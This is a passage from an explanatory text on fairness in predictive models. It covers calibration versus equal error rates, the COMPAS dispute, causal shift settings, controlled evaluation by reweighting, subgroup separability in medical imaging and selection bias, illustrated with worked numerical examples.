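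Simoiu and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the thresholds directly. They assumed that risk within each race and police department follows a particular family of curves, and fitted the curves and the thresholds together. They applied this method to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which by the outcome test means bias against white drivers. With the new method, they estimated a threshold of about 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which means bias against Black drivers. In their fitted model, the success rate was higher for Black drivers because a larger number of them had a high risk.

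That explanation is plausible, since stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. But Gaebler and Goel (2024) acknowledge in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the method's estimates are sensitive to the assumed curves and that the data alone do not determine the thresholds.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler check, under which officers discriminate against a group only if they search its members more often and those searches turn up contraband less often. They prove that this rule is reliable if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. In the worked example, group A makes up 22% of the people at 0.1, 67% at 0.4 and 80% at 0.8, so the condition holds. Officers search group A more often, but those searches also turn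 up contraband more often, so the rule correctly does not indicate discrimination. The condition fails in Simoiu and colleagues' case of discrimination against blue drivers, because blue drivers are over-represented at both very low and very high risk. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops. When they applied the rule to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

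In 2018 Corbett-Davies and colleagues extended the argument to algorithms. An algorithm that flags everyone above a certain score does the same thing as an officer who searches everyone above a certain level of suspicion, so its error rates are just as hard to interpret. They concluded that unequal error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) later used "infra-marginality" in another sense, for the share of decisions that depart from a single threshold on true risk. The optimal model in the worked example has no infra-marginality in this sense, although its error rates differ between groups for the reason Ayres described.

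### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a simple identity that links a group's base rate to its precision and error rates. Let p be the base rate and PPV the precision. The people whom the model correctly flags make up a share p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − p, gives

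$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

In group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. In group B it is 0.299 × 0.25 × 0.348 = 0.026.

If a model has the same precision and true positive rate in two groups with different base rates, the last two factors are equal across the groups but p/(1 − p) is not. If the model identifies any true positives, its false positive rates must therefore differ unless both are zero. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a computer or a judge makes it.

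Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem about calibrated scores with a similar calculation. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x that of people without it. Calibration within each group makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

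The theorem's other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can then hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model must give a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone who does not. In the worked example, people with the outcome score 0.64 on average in group A and 0.45 in group B, while people without it average 0.36 in group A and 0.16 in group B.

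The proof requires calibration within each group. A group-aware optimum always has it, but a group-blind optimum may not, so a group-blind model can sometimes satisfy the other two conditions by being miscalibrated for each group. Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways in which groups can differ and found that neither kind of optimum guaranteed equal performance on every measure in any of them. They also found that differences in the distribution of the optimal scores can always explain differences in performance between group-aware optima. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed that the conflict with separation extends to models that are close to the optimum.

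Equal base rates make it possible to meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but a Bayes-optimal model may still not meet them. Suppose group C has 750 people with a risk of 0.4 and 250 with a risk of 0.8. Its base rate is 50%, the same as group A's. The optimal model has an error rate of 35% in group C, a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 26%, 64% and 16% in group A. These rates differ because risk is spread differently within the two groups. Giving everyone in both groups a score of 0.5 would meet all the conditions, but the scores wouldn't distinguish between people.

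Perfect prediction also removes the conflict, but even the Bayes-optimal model cannot achieve it in the worked example, where nobody has a risk of 0% or 100%. Better inputs can still narrow the gaps. If a new test separated people with a 2% risk from people with a 98% risk, and the base rates stayed the same, the true positive rates would be 98% and 93%, and the false positive rates 2% and 0.6%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

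### The COMPAS dispute

These results explain why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. Like ProPublica, she counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Precision was roughly equal for the two groups at that cut-off and every higher one, which supported Northpointe. But in the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. Given this difference, COMPAS could not have had equal precision and also equal true and false positive rates. Some of ProPublica's critics thought a cut-off of 7 would have been more suitable, but the error rates differed there too.

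The identity also shows roughly how much the base rates matter. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so with equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2. Most of the remaining difference comes from the true positive rate, since COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black defendants who reoffended than of white defendants who reoffended.

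The identity holds for bad models as well as good ones, so it proves only that some imbalance was unavoidable at equal precision. The imbalance in COMPAS may still have been larger than necessary. Chouldechova also compared defendants who did not reoffend, adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. The odds of being labelled high risk were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment. If COMPAS depended only on those variables, and the regression captured their effects properly, the adjustment should have removed the difference. Something else probably contributes to it, and the regression doesn't show whether that is a good predictor of reoffending or merely a stand-in for race.

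An unavoidable gap can also do harm. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a harsher penalty to everyone labelled high risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the harsh and lenient penalties. If a high-risk label meant a year in custody, these people would serve an average of 0.16 years in group A and 0.026 years in group B.

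Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard equal error rates as a poor definition of fairness, so they are not very concerned that the theorems show it conflicts with calibration. They accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but argue that calling an algorithm unfair for measuring current risk accurately is misleading. Equalising the error rates would also typically require a different threshold for each group and reduce accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues take no side, saying only that almost any risk score will be open to reasonable complaints of bias.

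All of this assumes that the data record reoffending correctly. Chouldechova points out that they include only offences that came to light, so the comparison could mislead if the police catch offenders more often in one group than in the other.

### Why a gap in a real model may have another cause

A model can produce exactly the error rates in the worked example without being optimal. Suppose that, of the 200 people in group B who score 0.4, 100 have a risk of 0.7 and 100 have a risk of 0.1. The inputs distinguish them, but the developers had too few examples from group B for the model to learn the difference. Its error rates are unchanged, and its scores are still calibrated because 40% of those 200 people have the outcome. But a Bayes-optimal model would flag the 100 people at 0.7. The error rate in group B would fall from 17% to 13%, and the true positive rate would rise from 35% to 65%,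 about the same as in group A. Here the model's excess error accounts for the entire gap in true positive rates, and neither the error rates nor a calibration check would reveal that excess error.

The causes are just as hard to tell apart in practice. The model in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. An algorithm sorted 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups, across which the true positive rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 and the AUC from 0.67 to 0.89. The paper treats both measures as independent of prevalence, the base rate of the condition, so it concludes that prevalence cannot fully explain the gaps between subgroups.

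That conclusion is reasonable, but the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the model. Groups A and C have the same prevalence, yet the optimal model's true positive rates for them are 64% and 40%. The algorithm also used the model's own predictions to form the subgroups, which can create large differences by itself. In the subgroup with a true positive rate of 0.98, the model also flagged 98% of the patients without the condition. If an analyst selected only the people in the worked example with a risk of 0.8, an optimal model would flag all of them, so its true and false positive rates would both be 100%.

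Subgroups based on patients' records avoid this problem. The true positive rate was 0.60 for Black patients and 0.43 for white patients, and the false positive rates were 0.11 and 0.06. The published figures imply that roughly 20% of the Black patients and 14% of the white patients had the condition. A higher base rate can raise both the true and false positive rates at the optimum. The AUC was also almost the same for the two groups (0.86 and 0.85), so this gap may well be one that better fitting cannot remove.

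Some evidence suggests excess error for patients with pacemakers, who were common in one of the worst-performing subgroups. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that subgroup, using the same inputs, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate for patients known to have pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. An optimal model would have had little room for such a gain. But the improvement is weak evidence that the original model fitted these patients badly, because only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations and the average can rise just because a model flags more or fewer people.

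## Tracing a gap to the way the groups differ

Error rates alone rarely show the cause of a gap, so an analyst can learn more by asking how the groups differ. They may differ in their inputs, in the risk associated with the same inputs, in their base rates, or in how the outcome affects the inputs. Each difference affects a Bayes-optimal model differently. The analyst can work out these effects in advance and compare them with the real model's behavior.

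Pfohl and colleagues work out these consequences with causal graphs, which have a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Missing arrows imply that some variables are independent given others. For example, if the only link between group and outcome runs through the inputs, then Y is independent of A given X, and the group-blind and group-aware optimal models are the same.

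The arrow runs from the inputs X to the outcome Y when the inputs help cause the outcome, as a borrower's debts help cause a default. It runs from Y to X, called the anticausal direction, when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Pfohl and colleagues connect group membership A to X or Y with a double-headed arrow, rather than treating it as a direct cause of anything. The double-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured factor, such as diet or access to a doctor, that affects the variable and is more common in one group.

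### Four kinds of difference, and their combinations

Under covariate shift, the groups differ in their inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk. Suppose one town has more new drivers than another, but drivers with the same experience are equally likely to crash in both. The first town will have more crashes, but a driver's town doesn't help predict whether they will crash once their experience is known. The worked example of groups A and B is also a case of covariate shift.

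In outcome shift, the groups have the same distribution of inputs, but the same inputs carry different risks in each group. The relationship between body mass index and diabetes is close to this. Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, followed 1.47 million adults in England for a median of 6.5 years. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that South Asian people with an index of 23.9 developed type 2 diabetes as often as white people with an index of 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The equivalent figure was 26.9 for Chinese people and 28.1 for Black people. Also adjusting for smoking and deprivation made little difference.

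These groups also differ in their inputs. On average, the white patients were about nine years older than the South Asian patients and had a slightly higher body mass index. Pfohl and colleagues call this combination a complex causal shift.

Under label shift, the groups have different base rates, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs. During a flu outbreak in one city, a larger share of patients there have flu than elsewhere, but flu causes the same symptoms everywhere. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, which is more common in older people. This would be label shift if the scans showed only the effects of the disease and those effects looked the same at every age.

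Presentation shift means that the base rates are equal but the outcome affects the inputs differently in each group. Heart attacks are a familiar example. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women* combines 15 studies of 10,730 patients with a suspected heart attack or a closely related emergency. Women were 1.4 times as likely as men to have nausea or vomiting and 1.78 times as likely to have shoulder pain. The results were consistent among patients with a confirmed diagnosis, which matters because presentation shift concerns people with the same outcome.

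Such a difference need not be biological. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a case in which doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe on that group's chest X-rays. When the base rates also differ, Pfohl and colleagues call this a complex anticausal shift. Breast cancer is an example. It is much rarer in men than in women, and Jones and colleagues note that it also appears differently in men because their breast density differs.

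Data can rule out some of these graphs, because two of them imply independences that an analyst can test. Covariate shift implies that Y is independent of A given X, and label shift implies that X is independent of A given Y. The two complex shifts imply no such independence, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

Data also don't show whether a difference is fair. Jones and colleagues compare breast density with a referral policy that sends patients for ultrasound scans later in some places than in others. Both make the same disease look different across groups, and observational data can't be used to tell their causal graphs apart, but only the referral policy is unfair. As a rough guide, they suggest asking whether the difference would still exist if the model were used in an unbiased setting.

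### What the optimum shows in each setting

Label shift has the most surprising consequences. Suppose a rapid flu test detects 80% of cases and comes back positive for 10% of people without flu. These rates are the same in two cities with the same number of patients, but only city 1 has an outbreak.

| Per 100 patients | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with flu | 50 | 10 |
| Positive tests | 45 | 17 |
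| Positive tests in patients with flu | 40 | 8 |
| Risk of flu after a positive test | 89% | 47% |
| Risk of flu after a negative test | 18% | 2% |

The group-blind optimum uses only the test result. It gives everyone who tests negative a score of 0.09 and everyone who tests positive a score of 0.77, because 48 of the 62 positive tests come from people with flu. This model satisfies separation, because 80% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it score 0.77 in both cities. But it violates sufficiency, because patients who score 0.77 have an 89% risk of flu in city 1 and a 47% risk in city 2.

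The group-aware optimum also uses the city as an input, so it returns the four risks in the table. Its scores satisfy sufficiency but not separation. With a threshold of one half, it flags nobody in city 2, so its true positive rate there is zero, compared with 80% for the group-blind optimum. It still makes fewer mistakes. Per 100 patients in city 2, it misses all 10 cases but raises no false alarms, while the group-blind optimum misses 2 cases and raises 9 false alarms. A clinic that wanted to find flu cases would need a lower threshold.

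The next table gives Pfohl and colleagues' results for all six settings, with a reason for each. "Yes" means the setting guarantees the property, and "no" means the property could hold only by coincidence.

| Setting | Sufficiency, group-blind | Sufficiency, group-aware | Separation, group-blind | Separation, group-aware | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No | The two optima coincide, but the groups have different risk distributions |
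| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No | The group-blind optimum averages risks that differ between groups |
| Complex causal shift | No | Yes | No | No | The groups differ in their inputs and in the risk that the same inputs carry |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No | People with the same outcome have similar inputs, but the group-aware optimum also uses the base rate |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No | People with the same outcome have different inputs in different groups |
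| Complex anticausal shift | No | Yes | No | No | The groups differ in base rate and in how the outcome affects the inputs |

The group-aware optimum satisfies sufficiency in every setting because its score is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs and the group. Among people with the same score, group membership therefore adds no information about the outcome. Under label shift, any score that depends only on the inputs satisfies separation, however inaccurate it is, because people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in every group. Even a model that gave high scores to negative flu tests and low scores to positive ones would satisfy separation.

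Pfohl and colleagues' central result is that optimality does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings, because none of them makes the joint distribution of scores and outcomes the same for every group. Equal true and false positive rates are not enough to make it the same. In the flu model, the group-blind optimum has equal true and false positive rates in both cities, but its error rate is 15% in city 1 and 11% in city 2, and its precision is 89% in city 1 and 47% in city 2.

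Presentation shift can open a gap even when base rates are equal. Suppose half the men and half the women at a clinic have a disease. A symptom occurs in 90% of the ill men, 60% of the ill women and 10% of healthy people of either sex. Both optima flag everyone with the symptom, and they are wrong about 10% of the men and 25% of the women. Jones and colleagues similarly conclude that when a disease presents differently across groups in medical images, it may not be equally predictable in all of them, so a performance gap by itself is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of a model's bias.

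### Controlled evaluation

If some gap is normal even for an optimal model, the analyst needs to know how much of an observed gap comes from the difference between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues estimate this by comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a control variable V, which is usually the inputs X, the outcome Y or the score R.
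2. Train a separate model to estimate P(A = a | V), the probability that a person with a given value of V belongs to group a.
3. Give every person in the test data, whatever their group, a weight equal to that probability. The weighted population now has the same distribution of V as group a.
4. Compute the performance measure on the weighted population. The result is $M_a$.
5. Subtract $M_a$ from the group's own performance to get $T_a$.

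If m is the measure for one person, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, then

$$M_a = \frac{\sum_i P(A=a \mid V_i)\, m_i}{\sum_i P(A=a \mid V_i)}, \qquad T_a = E[m \mid A=a] - M_a.$$

In the worked example, the optimal model makes 260 mistakes in group A and 170 in group B, so the pooled error rate is 430 out of 2,000, or 21.5%. Group B's error rate is 17%, 4.5 points lower. To find out whether risk levels account for the difference, we use risk level as the control variable and weight each person by the share of people at their risk level who belong to group B.

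| True risk | People in both groups | Share in B (the weight) | Weighted number | Error rate | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.78 | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 0.33 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,000 | | 170 |

The weighted error rate is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. This equals group B's own error rate, so $T_B$ is zero. The same calculation for group A gives 26%, which also equals its own error rate. The groups' risk levels therefore account for the entire gap.

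A small T on one measure can mislead, because T may be large on another. Suppose the analyst controls for the outcome instead, by reweighting the population to group B's base rate of 23%. The weighted error rate is then 16.5%, half a point below group B's 17%, so base rates seem to account for nearly all of the gap. But the true positive rate is 35% in group B and 55% in the pooled population. Reweighting by the outcome cannot change the 55%, since the calculation includes only people who have the outcome, so T on this measure is minus 20 points.

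Pfohl and colleagues use "explain" in a strict sense that avoids this trap. V explains a difference in performance if, among people with the same V, scores and outcomes are jointly independent of group. T is then zero on every measure. Which variable does this depends on the setting and on the model:

| Setting | Group-blind optimum | Group-aware optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X or R | X or R |
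| Label shift | Y | R |
| Any other setting above | None of the three | R |

Controlling for X works under covariate shift because people with the same inputs have the same score and the same risk. Controlling for Y works under label shift as long as the model ignores group membership. Controlling for R works in every setting for the group-aware optimum, because its scores always satisfy sufficiency.

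The method can also serve as a test when the causal graph is unknown. For a group-blind model, controlling for X tests whether Y is independent of A given X. Controlling for R tests sufficiency, whatever the model's inputs. A badly fitted model can also pass these tests, so a T of zero does not show that the model is good.

### Choosing the control variable

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, warn that choosing a control variable requires domain knowledge and that an inappropriate choice can produce misleading results. In practice, the variable is not always X, Y or R. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) controls for treatment guidelines when comparing error rates between groups in a system that reviews requests for medical treatment. Some guidelines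 had higher error rates than others, so a group could have a high error rate just because its requests fell under difficult guidelines. The company therefore estimated each group's error rate under the same mix of guidelines. This is reasonable if the question is whether the system treats similar requests alike. But if the system worked badly on guidelines that mostly concern one group, the adjustment would remove that problem from the comparison.

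*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a controlled comparison can change the result. Glocker and colleagues sampled 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, and trained a separate neural network on about 60% of each sample. Both datasets contained many more white patients than Black or Asian ones, and the Black patients were several years younger on average. The researchers set each threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. They then resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease.

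| Label and measure | Black patients, original | White patients, original | Black patients, resampled | White patients, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate, CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", false positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate, CheXpert | 71% | 77% | 72% | 78% |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | 79% | 84% | 80% | 85% |

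A false positive for "no finding" means the model clears a patient who has a condition. The gap between groups in this error rate vanished in CheXpert and mostly vanished in MIMIC-CXR, which suggests the make-up of the test data caused it. Age and the mix of diseases probably explain the change more than the frequency of "no finding" does, because changing how common a label is does not by itself change its false positive rate.

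Resampling hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting it in Black patients. The evidence is stronger for CheXpert, where the AUC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. In MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 and 0.89, so the model ranked Black patients at least as well, and the lower detection rate may reflect the shared threshold. Resampling rules out age and disease rates as the main cause, but effusions may look different on the two groups' X-rays, the models may fit Black patients badly, or, as Glocker and colleagues point out, the recorded diagnoses may be less accurate for some groups.

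### Comparing groups where they overlap

Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group, using weights that always lie between 0 and 1. An analyst could instead reweight the group to resemble the population, but the weights would be proportional to 1/P(A = a | V). If only one in a hundred people with some value of V belongs to the group, that person gets a weight of 100, and the estimate depends heavily on a few people.

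Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve the same problem by comparing two populations only where they overlap. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two populations with inputs x, they define a shared distribution

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

It gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both populations and none to inputs that are absent from either. To estimate it, an analyst trains a model to predict which population a person comes from, then gives the most weight to people with the highest predicted probability of coming from the other population.

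In the worked example, the shared distribution puts 42% of people at a risk of 0.1, 36% at 0.4 and 22% at 0.8. The optimal model's error rate on it is 23%, whether the analyst uses people from group A or from group B. The 9-point gap between the groups then has three parts:

- Going from group A's inputs to the shared inputs lowers the error rate from 26% to 23%.
- Replacing people from group A with people from group B who have the same inputs leaves it at 23%.
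- Going from the shared inputs to group B's inputs lowers it from 23% to 17%.

The two changes in inputs account for the whole gap. If people with the same inputs had different risks, the middle step would usually change the error rate too. Cai and colleagues caution that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so the 3 points and 6 points matter less than their sum.

The method was designed for models trained in one setting and used in another, and was tested on census data with differences its designers had created. In one test, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment without information on education was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to people with the same inputs having different outcomes in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy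 in Maryland to 70%.

In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. Most of the loss on the general population came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The size of each term can therefore help developers choose a remedy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) further divides the terms among individual variables, so a team can find out, for instance, whether a few diagnoses account for most of a gap.

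The two approaches suit different questions. Cai and colleagues compare two populations and separate differences in inputs from differences in risk, but their central comparison provides little information about people who are unlike anyone in the other group. Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with everyone, which is easier when there are many groups. They also applied both sets of weights to the same simulated data and got largely consistent results.

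### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested their predictions on artificial data, for which they knew the causal graph. For each setting they generated 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases, with two groups and a single numerical input. The groups differed greatly. Under label shift, for example, their base rates were 50% and 10%, and under outcome shift a higher input raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. They fitted three kinds of model, all built from decision trees: one that received only the input, one that also received the group, and a separate model for each group.

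The results generally matched the theory. Adding the group as an input improved the predicted probabilities in every setting except covariate shift and a special case in which the other inputs almost determined the group. It often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate while lowering the other. Models without the group were miscalibrated within groups wherever the theory predicted it, and adding the group fixed this.

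Controlled evaluation also worked as expected. For models that did not use the group as an input, controlling for X removed the gaps only under covariate shift and in the special case, while controlling for Y removed them only under label shift. Controlling for R removed them when the scores satisfied sufficiency. These models had one input and 50,000 training cases, so they were probably close to optimal, and the simulations therefore tested the method under favourable conditions.

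Pfohl and colleagues then used California census data, for which nobody knows the true graph. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under who earned less than $30,000 had public health insurance.

| Group | People, income task | Earned over $50,000 | People, insurance task | Had public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
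| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |

In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and controlling for the inputs generally did not explain the gaps. Without race and ethnicity, the scores violated sufficiency for nearly every group. So people with the same recorded inputs seem to have different chances of being publicly insured depending on their group. In the income task, adding race and ethnicity helped less and controlling for the inputs explained more of the gaps, so the data were closer to covariate shift. Miscalibration appeared to be minor in both tasks.

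The exception in the income task was the "Other" group, which combined American Indians and Alaska Natives with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The model without race and ethnicity as inputs violated sufficiency for this group. Adding them did not fix the problem, but training a separate model for each group did.

A group-aware optimum always satisfies sufficiency, so the violation that remained after adding race and ethnicity points to a poor fit. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the group's small size, less than 1% of the income data. Learning patterns specific to so few people does little to reduce the total error that the model is trained to minimise. A separate model only has to fit this group, but it has much less data, so this remedy could fail for a smaller group or a harder task.

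These results describe the census records rather than the population of California, because Pfohl and colleagues did not apply the survey's weights. They recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

### When the inputs reveal the group

In the simulations' special case, the two groups were separable, meaning that their inputs overlapped so little that a model could infer a person's group from them. Adding group membership as an input then gives the model little new information, so the group-blind and group-aware optima are almost the same, whatever causal graph produced the data.

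In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how separable groups are in medical images by training models to predict a patient's group from the image alone. They found that separability depends on both the type of image and the group.

| Images | Group | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | Sex | 0.64 |
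| Skin images | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin images | Age, under 60 or not | 0.80 |
| Photographs of the retina | Age, under 60 or not | 0.81 |
| Skin images | Lighter or darker skin | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, two datasets | Age, under 60 or not | 0.92 and 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, two datasets | Race, white or not | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays, two datasets | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

Withholding a patient's sex from a model that reads chest X-rays therefore makes little difference to what it could learn. It might matter for retinal photographs, if the same image indicated a different risk for men than for women.

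To find out whether a disease model uses this information, researchers often test whether its internal features can predict a patient's group. Glocker and colleagues applied this test to a network trained only on everyday photographs. Its features predicted patients' race from chest X-rays about as well as the disease model's did, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79. A positive result therefore does not show that a disease model relies on race.

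Some developers try to remove group information from a model's internal features, an approach called fair representation learning. Jones and Glocker proved that, if future cases resemble the training data, removing information that an ordinary model would use also removes something relevant to the outcome. The approach can help only if the link between group and outcome in the training data is absent from future cases.

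Separability also weakens controlled evaluation. If nobody outside group B has inputs like those of its members, controlling for X gives a weight of 1 to everyone in group B and 0 to everyone else. The method then compares the group with itself, so $T_B$ is zero for any model. The method of Cai and colleagues has the same problem, but it is easier to notice there because the shared distribution contains almost nobody. Controlling for R can still be informative, since people with different inputs can have the same score.

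Finally, separability affects which groups lose accuracy when the training data contain mistakes. Jones and colleagues relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data, then tested the resulting models on the original labels. When the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group, probably because the correct labels from the other group outweighed the wrong ones. When the groups were easier to distinguish, accuracy tended to fall more for the mislabelled group, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for it. Their analysis also implies that if groups are hard to distinguish and there are enough mistakes to do damage, performance will fall by a similar amount in every group, so comparing groups will not reveal the problem.

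## When the data misrepresent the people or the outcome

A dataset can mislabel patients or cover the wrong people. In either case, more data from the same source only make the model estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

### When selection does no harm

Following Pfohl and colleagues, write S = 1 for people who enter the data, and let Z stand for whatever the model receives, either X alone or X and the group. With unlimited data the model learns P(Y = 1 | Z, S = 1), but its users need P(Y = 1 | Z). Bayes' rule relates the two:

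$$P(Y=1 \mid Z, S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid Z)\cdot\frac{P(S=1 \mid Y=1, Z)}{P(S=1 \mid Z)}.$$

The fraction equals 1 when people with the same inputs are equally likely to enter the data whether or not they have the outcome, meaning that S is independent of Y given Z. The optimum for the data is then also the optimum for the full population, as long as some people with each set of inputs enter the data.

A hospital that recruits mostly older patients meets this condition if age is one of the inputs and recruitment does not otherwise depend on who is ill. A disease register violates it if some people die before they can enrol, because ill people are then less likely to appear in the register than others of the same age.

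Lending is a harder case, because a bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If loan officers used only information that the new model also receives, the condition holds wherever they accepted some applicants. If they also relied on impressions from interviews, the accepted applicants probably repay more often than rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs would have, and the model will overestimate how often the rejected ones would repay. Measuring fairness among accepted applicants can also mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can accept equally qualified people from each group even though the groups as a whole are not equally qualified.

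Unrepresentative data can change a model's measured error rate even when the same model is still optimal. In the worked example, the optimal model is wrong for 26% of group A. If the data left out half of the people in group A who have a risk of 0.4, the same model would appear to be wrong for 22.5% of the group.

### When selection depends on the outcome

Pfohl and colleagues worked out what happens to an optimum learned on selected data when developers apply it to everyone. For the group-aware optimum, the answer is the same in all the causal settings described earlier:

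| What selection depends on | Sufficiency in the full population | Calibration within each group |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, the group or both | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| The outcome alone | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The outcome and the inputs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The outcome and the group | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The pattern is easiest to see in odds, the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of no outcome. Suppose the data keep a share $k_1$ of the people with the outcome (the cases) and a share $k_0$ of those without it. Then

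$$\text{odds in the data} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{k_1}{k_0}.$$

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data kept 80% of cases ($k_1$) and 40% of non-cases ($k_0$), which doubles everyone's odds. A true risk of 0.4 becomes 0.57 in both groups. The scores are wrong in the same way for everyone, so people with the same score still have the same true risk, whatever their group. This no longer holds if $k_1/k_0$ differs between groups, and it may not hold if the ratio depends on the inputs, because people from different groups may reach the same score with different inputs.

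The group-blind optimum is more fragile because it averages the groups' risks according to their shares of the data. Even selection that depends only on the group can change it, unless Y is independent of A given X. In the earlier example with risks of 0.6 and 0.3, the optimum was 0.45 for groups of equal size. It would fall to 0.375 if the data included only a third of the higher-risk group and all of the other.

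Another simulation shows how much selection can distort the data. The data included 80% of non-cases in both groups, but only 50% of cases in one group and 25% in the other. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 people from each group, all with a true risk of 0.4.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 400 |
| Non-cases | 600 | 600 |
| Cases in the data | 200 | 100 |
| Non-cases in the data | 480 | 480 |
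| Risk in the data | 29% | 17% |

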